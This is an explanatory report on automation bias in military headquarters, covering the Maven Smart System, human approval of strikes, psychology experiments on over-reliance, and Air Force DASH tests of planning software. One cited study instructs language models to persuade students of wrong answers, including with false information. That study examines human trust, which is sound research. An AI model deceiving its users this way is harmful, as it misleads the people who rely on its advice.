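# Automation bias in military headquarters and the belief that machine speed wins wars

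## What is automation bias, and where can it arise in a headquarters?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, even when the output is wrong. Psychologists studied it early on among pilots, who work with flight computers and automatic warnings. Military headquarters now use software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts plans, so the bias can affect decisions about whom to attack and when. Critics of military AI, including the political theorist Elke Schwarz, argue that armed forces are especially prone to it. They also argue that military doctrine, the official teaching on how to fight, treats working at machine speed as a near guarantee of victory. Machine speed means a pace of analysis and decision set by computers, faster than people can follow step by step.

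### The basic terms

Suppose a headquarters is searching for a missile-launching truck. Software that scans drone video labels a vehicle in a farmyard as the launcher, but an informant in the village has reported that the farmer parks a grain lorry there. An analyst who reads both and still forwards the sighting as a launcher makes a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the machine advised it. Now suppose the real launcher is under a net in a nearby wood, where the software has marked nothing. An analyst who has a radio intercept from that wood, but does nothing with it because no alert appeared, makes an omission error, which means failing to act because the machine gave no prompt.

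Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the US Army's leadership centre at Fort Leavenworth, explains both errors to Army leaders in an article for the Modern War Institute. He attributes omission errors partly to overload, since leaders with too much information may be unable to pick out what matters unless the machine flags it. He also cites NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper checklists. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less among themselves before deciding. Less discussion matters in a headquarters because colleagues there catch many mistakes by arguing about them. Hay adds that the full extent of the bias in Army units under combat stress is still unknown.

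Complacency is lax monitoring of a machine that has worked well so far. If the software has labelled two hundred vehicles correctly, the analyst may stop opening the video behind each label, and will then miss a grain lorry that the software mislabels. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, but a complacent analyst never looks at the evidence that the machine is wrong, while an analyst with automation bias may look at it and discount it.

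Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An officer who once saw the software label a combine harvester as a launcher may ignore its alerts for the rest of the campaign, even though it finds more launchers than his analysts do.

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its measured reliability warrants. Suppose tests show that the software's labels are right 95% of the time over open desert and 60% of the time over towns. An officer with calibrated trust acts on a desert label after a brief look, but asks for a second source before acting on a label in a town. Without knowing the error rate, nobody can tell whether a staff that accepts nearly everything from its software is showing automation bias or simply has good software.

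### What a headquarters staff does

A commander cannot read every report or work out every plan, so a staff does this work. The intelligence section collects reports from drones, satellites, intercepted radio traffic, informants and units in the field. It turns them into an intelligence picture, an account of where the enemy is, what they are doing and what they may do next. Targeting officers use that picture to draw up a target list, which ranks the things worth striking by priority. Planners prepare courses of action, which are detailed options for the mission, and the commander chooses among them. Military lawyers advise on whether a strike is lawful, and the intelligence section assesses the damage afterward. The "kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

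The staff leaves something out at every handover. Thousands of reports become one map, then a list, then two or three options, and the commander may see a single page. He depends on the people below him to have left out the right things. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says AI appeals to commanders because they must combine a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides.

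### The Maven Smart System

The main decision-support system in US headquarters is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a narrow experiment the Pentagon launched in 2017. Analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame, and Maven's software was meant to find the objects of interest for them, according to Newsmax. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, drove the work, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). Google was the original AI contractor, but in 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the company declined to renew the contract. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over the central role. In May 2024 it won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven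 AI tools*).

Maven's feeds now include intelligence reports, satellite imagery and maps as well as drone video, and officials say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Users can identify targets, weigh possible responses and track outcomes in one interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has already replaced between six and ten older systems.

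Maven's user base doubled in 2026, from about 50,000 people in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, took place between those dates. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets there in 38 days. In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and an office to manage it over the long term, so the order would turn an experiment into standard equipment. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, reported the order but did not report that it had been carried out. Allies have bought the system too. NATO adopted it in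 March 2025, and Poland signed a contract in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

### One sighting on its way to the commander

Suppose the missile launcher is real this time, and a drone films it. Software first scans the video and flags the vehicle. People may never look at footage the software doesn't flag, so an omission error can begin at this stage, before any officer has made a decision.

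Next, software sorts the label with other reports from the same area and summarises them. Some of these reports are now created within the system, because Marines file their situation reports through a Maven application. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite and drone imagery, and the data then go to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to people familiar with the technology who spoke to the BBC (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). CSET warns that such models can present wrong information with confidence and make up justifications for it. A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. If it omits an informant's report of a grain lorry, the analyst no longer sees any evidence against the label.

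Software then ranks the possible targets. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a typical case in which analysts receive the ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An officer with a long list to clear may treat the rank and confidence level as settled, which would be a commission error if a target listed as a launcher were actually a lorry.

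Software also drafts the options. Newsmax reports that a Pentagon official has demonstrated how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assesses the available forces and presents a commander with choices. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's hypothetical case, the target prepares to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already on station. The revised plan involves a munition with a larger blast radius. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer must use the software's estimates to weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. A course of action usually needs two kinds of prediction, which deserve different degrees of trust. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a bomb will land, from predictions of human behaviour, for which good models and data do not exist.

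Last, software writes for the commander. Officials often used language models to compile one-page briefs for the chain of command, according to a BBC source who had seen a demonstration of Maven. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, a tool in Maven summarises the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports a command official's claim that this work used to occupy four or five people for hours, but notes that nobody has verified the time saved.

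The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the strike. A person is therefore involved at every handover, but these people check one another less than their number suggests, because the analyst, targeting officer, planner and commander may all be reading products of the same software. If the first label was wrong, the later documents will repeat it, and the repetition will look like confirmation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this as a problem of framing, in which the system has shaped the decision before the human becomes involved.

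Speed leaves less time for each check. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave figures in a television interview on 11 October 2026, recorded in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports his claim that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the 50 planners worked ten eight-hour days, they had four hours of labour for each strike, compared with about 14 seconds for the single planner. Sankar speaks as the supplier, and other staff may have vetted the targets before the four hours begin. Even so, 14 seconds is too short for anyone to open and read the sources behind an entry.

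### Which language model Maven uses

Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Claude, from the US company Anthropic. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products, after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude at the end of September, both within Maven and in operations against Iran.

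The accounts agree that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products as of October. A department spokesperson confirmed this to MeriTalk in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In his interview, Sankar said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can run on their own machines. Maven therefore no longer depends on a single language model.

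The change of model affects how well analysts can calibrate their trust, because an analyst who has learned where one model tends to go wrong must learn this again for the next. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but neither comparison covers how often the models are wrong.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

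Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a person orders the strike. The United Nations describes a lethal autonomous weapon, in wording quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), as a system that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, similarly covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this exclusion is a mistake because it rests on the assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. A recommendation can contribute to a wrongful killing even when no autonomous weapon is involved. It is disputed whether staff relied too much on Maven before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

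Maven keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens. In other arrangements a person only supervises, which many writers call being "on the loop". An air-defence battery in automatic mode, for example, fires at incoming missiles unless its operator stops it. If a commander in the loop ignores a recommendation, no strike follows, but if an operator on the loop overlooks a wrong identification, the battery fires. Automation bias can defeat either safeguard, because a commander may approve a strike too readily and an operator may fail to intervene. A commander who must approve hundreds of targets a day may also come to work much like a supervisor, stopping only the entries that look odd.

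### The two claims

The description of a 2026 episode of the podcast Command and Control, with Schwarz as guest, puts the critics' case strongly. It describes a tendency, "particularly in militaries", to "view machines as less fallible than humans", with the rapid adoption of AI tools in headquarters as a notable sign. It adds that many in uniform regard operating at machine speed as "the panacea", and that doctrine offers those who achieve it "a preordained right to victory". The description does not attribute these sentences to Schwarz, whose own explanation of the deference to machines involves a growing sense of human inferiority to them.

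The claim about fallibility needs evidence that soldiers trust machines more than civilians do, or more than the machines' record warrants. The number of users doesn't show either, since people may adopt a tool because it works or because a superior insists on it. One US official, for example, told Vincent that he doesn't accept a staff product unless his team has run it through AI at least once.

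The belief that machine speed wins wars raises the questions of what doctrine promises and whether the promise is true. The official US term for the aim is decision advantage, which means deciding better and faster than an opponent. This is much less than a guarantee of victory. Stronger claims are easy to find outside doctrine. In a conference speech, Stanley calls the result of combining Maven with reworked military processes "magic on the battlefield". Not all soldiers share this enthusiasm. Hay, writing for Army leaders, expects the Army's future advantage to come from leaders who cope when the machines fail, not from the machines' speed.

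## Why do people expect machines to make fewer mistakes than people?

Automation bias is a behavior, and the belief that machines make fewer mistakes than people is only one of several causes psychologists have proposed for it. People sometimes follow wrong advice from a machine they don't rate highly, and sometimes ignore a machine they expect to outperform them.

### The belief that machines hardly err

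Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied this belief in three experiments, published in 2002, with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students judged whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, some with advice from a machine and others with advice from a person. The students expected the machine to make fewer errors than the person. Dzindolet's group attributed this to a "perfect automation schema", a ready-made expectation that people sometimes make mistakes but a working machine does not.

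The students instead relied mainly on their own eyes, and they were more likely to neglect useful advice from the machine than from the person. The experiments that gave the belief its name therefore recorded a good deal of algorithm aversion. The researchers' explanation was that people who expect a machine to be perfect quickly notice its mistakes.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces high trust in machines to a system's reputation and the user's own good experience with it. Both can be sensible grounds for trust, but people may extend that trust to the wrong kind of machine. A calculator follows exact rules and gets every sum right, whereas software that recognises vehicles makes statistical guesses and will sometimes be wrong even when it works as designed.

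The same article contrasts two explanations of automation bias, one that people trust a machine more than it deserves and the other that they use its output as a shortcut to avoid checking. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence, much as in complacency, and strong when a person knows of that evidence but follows the machine anyway.

### Saving effort

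Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose experiments in the 1990s shaped the study of automation bias, favoured the effort-saving explanation. They defined the bias as errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case that whatever the machine reports is true and that nothing is wrong when it reports nothing.

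Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people with a computer aid make mistakes that people without one avoid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always right.

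Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. In Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

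The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who didn't. According to the article's abstract, students without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong but not of the whole session. A commander who looked only at the totals would buy the aid. He might be right to, but he would replace many ordinary mistakes with a smaller number of mistakes that his staff had hardly ever made before.

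These results do not fit well with the idea that people must believe a machine is near perfect before they will follow its mistakes. After the session, students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% or 82%, when it was actually 94%. They may have lowered their estimates after noticing its failures, but they had still followed most of its wrong instructions. The effort-saving explanation does not fully fit the results either. Students with the aid found the work as hard as the others did and reported as much effort, and any effort the aid did save did not make them better with the joystick.

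Effort and attention probably do most to determine whether a person sees evidence that is hard to find, while their opinion of the machine has more influence on how they use evidence they have seen. Skitka's earlier studies, in which all the evidence was in plain view, found a strong link between believing that computers make better decisions and committing commission errors. Jovchevski and colleagues describe later work in which she found only a weak link. Placing the informant's report beside the software's label would help an analyst who is short of time, but it might do little for one who thinks the software is more reliable.

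### Professional pilots

Professional pilots have also followed false automated warnings, so the error is not limited to students with no expertise and little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put pilots of highly computerised aircraft through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one failure, a message falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs that would confirm a fire.

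When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, some remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Investigators often rely on interviews to find out whether an operator checked the evidence. If a false alarm can create a memory of evidence, an operator may honestly report a check that did not happen, or report confirmation from a check that found none.

In a 1992 simulator experiment, Mosier and colleagues measured the gap between electronic and paper checklists that Hay describes to Army leaders. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots complied when an electronic checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. A quarter of the pilots would probably have made the error without the electronic aid, so the aid accounts for the other 50 percentage points.

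The effect of experience varies. In the 1998 study, more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. When Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists wrong computer advice on mammograms in 2023, accuracy fell at every level of experience, but the least experienced were the most likely to follow the advice. One possible reason is that radiologists' experience is mostly in reading images, while airline pilots' experience includes thousands of hours in which the automation worked.

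### Attention drawn away from the raw data

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and proposed that attention connects complacency with automation bias. In their account, a person starts with some disposition to rely on a machine, which depends on the person's character, attitude to technology and sense of how reliable the machine is. When they are busy, they pay less attention to the data behind the machine's output and more to their other tasks. Usually the machine is right and nothing bad happens, which seems to confirm that checking was unnecessary, so next time they check less. This cycle repeats until an error has consequences that the person notices.

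Through this loop, an analyst can stop opening the videos behind the labels without ever deciding to neglect them. This is partly sensible, because his attention is limited and he has other work to do. But after a long run of correct labels, he checks all labels less, including those made in conditions where the software does worse.

Attention can also fail when people are looking at the right information. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which some people called up the readings that contradicted the machine but followed it anyway, apparently without taking in what the readings meant. Records of which files an analyst opened are therefore poor evidence that he weighed their contents.

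Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect novices and experts alike, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The last conclusion is a little too strong, because Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in an experiment on crews that training about automation bias reduced commission errors, though not omission errors. The attention account could explain the difference, since a trained person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to be suspicious of when an alert is missing.

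### Shared responsibility and workload

People often work less hard in a group than alone, because each expects the others to do some of the work. Psychologists call this social loafing. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that people may treat a machine as another member of the team and leave some of the monitoring to it.

Adding a second person might not help much, since that person can rely on both the machine and the colleague. Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Offices commonly use a second reader as a safeguard, but this experiment does not support the assumption that it works when both readers see the same machine output.

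A sense of personal responsibility may work better, but the evidence is thin. In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, and it may only mean that careful pilots both check things and describe themselves as accountable.

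Workload also contributes to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, which is why participants in the simulator experiments also have to operate a joystick. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Lighter workloads would presumably reduce the bias without removing it. Jovchevski and colleagues add that an operator whose workload makes checking impossible should not count as biased, and that the fault then lies with how others have arranged or used the system.

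### What fluent language models change

The aids in the older experiments produced a warning or a short instruction, whereas a language model gives reasons for its answer in confident prose and can respond to questions about it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do when such an answer is wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, each with a short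 explanation.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot's answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time, compared with 73.2% across all three experiments. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

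The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of on their own, and people without it failed more than half the puzzles, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because the experiment randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong. But that average includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, so the effect on those who did open it was probably larger than 14 points.

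Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from automation bias because, they argue, people stop reasoning altogether. Their experiments recorded answers and confidence, so they could not show directly whether anyone had stopped reasoning. The wrong answers fit the usual description of commission errors. Belief did matter here, since people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its mistakes. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

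The second experiment gave some of the participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers at about the same rate with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but the limit made them worse at solving puzzles themselves. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and compared people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and found the right one, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of following. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly tenfold. In the pooled data, more people under time pressure also rejected the wrong answer and then gave another wrong one. A targeting officer with a few seconds for each entry could be in the same position, suspicious of the software but unable to work out a better answer.

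In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without pay or feedback. They still followed the chatbot more than half the time when it was wrong. Because these participants received both payment and feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

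Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback alone. Students discussed five science and logic questions with an adviser that was in fact a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For some students it argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions, and for others it argued for the wrong answer each time. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student. Among 123 students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Among 128 students who got no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, respectively.

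The researchers expected students to pick up clues to the adviser's quality even without feedback, as people had done in some earlier experiments with human advisers. On the fifth question, students did not do this with a language model. Their trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. This is what one would expect from people who assume from the start that the adviser is reliable.

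However, much of the influence seems to have come from the conversation and not from faith in machines. The instructions in the first experiment didn't say that the students' adviser was a language model. A later experiment involved 420 students who had already answered a question correctly and with great confidence. Some then had a conversation, while others saw a single line, labelled as coming from an LLM assistant, that gave an answer without reasons. After the conversation, 42% of students abandoned the right answer, compared with only 17% after the single line. In the last experiment, people accepted advice from language models 83% of the time and from human advisers 65% of the time, a gap that could reflect better arguments as well as greater trust. The models were instructed to persuade, including with false information, so they are a harsher test than a program that summarises reports.

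*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. In intelligence work, "unidentified vehicle" is often the correct entry, but an analyst may be less inclined to write it when a plausible answer is on the screen.

### Why one visible error can destroy trust

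Dzindolet and colleagues used the camouflaged soldiers again in a 2003 paper. Students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err, for example because the shading of a tree can resemble a human shape. Students who had an explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

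Some arithmetic shows how a belief in near-perfect machines can produce this collapse. Suppose an officer thinks it 90% likely that his software is nearly perfect, with one error in 1,000 labels, and 10% likely that it is poor, with one error in four. Then he sees it label a combine harvester as a missile launcher. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, he multiplies each probability by the matching error rate. That gives 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for "nearly perfect" and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for "poor". He then divides the first result by the sum of the two, so the probability that the software is nearly perfect is now 0.0009 ÷ 0.0259, or about 3.5%.

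Suppose the officer also has a new analyst, who he thinks is 90% likely to be good and otherwise poor. He expects a good analyst to make one error in ten and a poor one to make one in four. After a single mistake, the probability that the analyst is good falls only to 78%. The officer reasoned correctly from his assumptions in both cases, but he wrongly assumed that software must be either nearly perfect or poor. He left out the possibility of software that errs once in twenty labels, which is still better than the analyst.

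Real people behave somewhat like this officer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), in which people who had seen an algorithm err avoided it even when it clearly outperformed human judgement. Some loss of trust is justified. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes student pilots who complied less with a collision warning as its false alarms increased. This improved their flying, because they no longer interrupted it for every alert.

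People are more likely to discover a machine's false alarms than its misses. A false alarm tends to come to light when someone checks a reported launcher and finds a combine harvester, but a launcher that the software missed may stay hidden under its net without anyone learning of the failure. An officer can therefore lose faith in the software's alerts, which he has seen go wrong, and still assume that an area is empty when the software reports nothing there.

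People may also keep trusting a fluent model after errors that would have made them give up on a simpler aid. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students became more cautious right after seeing the model proved wrong four times in a row. Even so, 21% of them let it change an answer they were sure of, and 61% did so when they were unsure.

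## Are machines in fact more reliable than staff officers?

If software were right more often than the officers who use it, a staff that always deferred to it would make fewer errors than one that overruled it. Some people who work on military software think it already is. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes a key member of the Maven team who told her, "The machine can't be worse than a human." He had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 and believed that an algorithm would never have taken the shot.

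### Experts against simple formulas

The best general evidence for his view is older than military AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of psychologists and other professionals with those of statistical formulas, which can be as simple as a checklist that adds a point for each warning sign. Gerras and Hill (2025), two professors at the US Army War College, draw on Meehl's research in the first of three essays on military AI. They write that the formulas were often very crude but consistently matched or beat the experts.

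Part of the explanation is that experts often reach different conclusions when they assess the same data twice. Suppose an intelligence officer must judge whether an enemy brigade is about to attack, and has six weak clues, including fuel deliveries, radio traffic and cancelled leave. On Monday he may give most weight to the radio traffic, and on Thursday to the fuel. One dramatic intercept may make him overlook the other five clues. A formula's weights stay the same from case to case, so even a formula with mediocre weights can outperform him over many cases.

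Other research is more favourable to experts. Gary Klein studied firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers at work and found that good ones recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before. They start with the action that worked then, check whether it suits the present case, and consider another only if it doesn't. This is fast and, among the best experts, very effective. Gerras and Hill use three conditions from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to explain why Klein's experts did well and Meehl's did badly. Intuition is trustworthy if the environment is regular enough to learn from, the expert has practised in it repeatedly, and feedback on each decision is quick and clear.

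Some staff work offers the conditions that build reliable intuition. An officer who estimates how long a convoy will take learns by evening whether he was right, and he may make hundreds of these estimates in a career. He makes far fewer predictions about how an enemy general will react to an attack, and may never learn whether a wrong one was due to bad judgement or bad luck. Gerras and Hill argue that war seldom offers the conditions for reliable intuition, and kills many of the people who might have learned from their mistakes.

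They conclude that the military should test whether human judgement is superior instead of assuming it is. They do not claim that machines are already better commanders, although a later essay in the series presents human reviewers as a bottleneck.

War deprives machines as well as officers of the conditions they need to learn, which is the weak point in Gerras and Hill's case. A statistical rule usually comes from records of past cases with known outcomes, and few such records exist for wars between modern armies. Gerras and Hill reply that newer AI systems can learn from very few examples, and that a machine can survive an error that would kill an officer. But the machine learns nothing from the error unless somebody discovers and records it. An enemy can also study a rule and exploit it, whereas the patients and students that psychologists studied had little reason to. Meehl's finding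 therefore applies best to narrow judgements that a staff makes often and can later check.

### The DASH exercises

In 2025, the US Air Force directly compared software with officers in three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The officers were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Small teams of programmers, most of them from private companies, wrote the software in about two weeks.

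In the first experiment, in April, the software worked out how a crew could respond, within the rules of engagement, to something that appeared on the battlefield, such as by attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers first played a combat scenario with their usual tools, and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force release, reports that with the software, decisions took a seventh of the time and there were three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as for people. Because the crews used their usual tools first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

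DASH-2, held in the summer, dealt with matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400-fold, based on one plan every 320 seconds against one every 0.8 seconds. For a commander waiting for the full set of options, the difference is smaller, at 120-fold.

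Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The general's example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was that a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks sensible, so an officer has to know the weapon to notice the error. If checking each plan takes one minute, the software's ten plans take just over ten minutes to produce and check, and the staff's three take 19 minutes, which reduces the software's speed advantage from 120-fold to less than twofold.

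The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as the human teams. This is compatible with the general's remarks if the human teams also wrote unworkable plans. The release adds that one adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its proportion of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The fault was presumably quick to fix, but until then it would have spoiled at least a fifth of the program's recommendations. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those 300 would be invalid, many of them for the same reason.

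In September, DASH-3 produced the figures that most favour the machine. Officers from the United States, Canada and Britain and software from seven teams wrote longer courses of action, which could combine aircraft, jamming, refuelling and cyber operations. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The officers took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

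### How far the DASH-3 result can be trusted

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is for human performance in general. The Air Force has not given the average for all the tools or the score of the best human team. A top score picked after the event tends to overstate how good the tool is, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. If seven tools each had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan and each attempted 20 problems, the top score would average about 95%. Luck of this size cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it could easily explain the difference between an excellent tool and a fairly good one.

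Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, explained other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the officers outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but had to plan for several kinds of forces at once, within an hour and under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had received about 20 pages of background, including tables of missiles and jammers, but many forgot or misremembered it.

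The best tool had more help with the same material. Its developers had put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something the program could use. The times of 19 minutes and one minute do not include this work, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the orders or the enemy's equipment changed.

The unfamiliar problems in DASH-3 weaken its results less than they might seem to, because a real war would also present staffs with problems they had not practised and more facts than they could remember. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can keep track of a long list of constraints when tired people cannot, but poor evidence about the people a headquarters would normally use, who are experienced planners working on familiar tasks.

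The simulation also could not represent most weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The general's example of what went wrong in DASH-2 was a failure to allow for cloud, so the 97% figure is weak evidence that the programmers had solved that problem.

The scoring is hard to assess. Henley's release does not define "viable and tactically valid", identify the judges or mention whether they knew which plans came from software. The Air Force sponsored the tools, ran the test and announced the result, and it appears not to have published the problems, the plans or the individual scores. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster", but a fall from 19 minutes to under one minute is a cut of about 95%. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that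 gave her a starting point, so a plan may have counted as viable while still needing substantial work.

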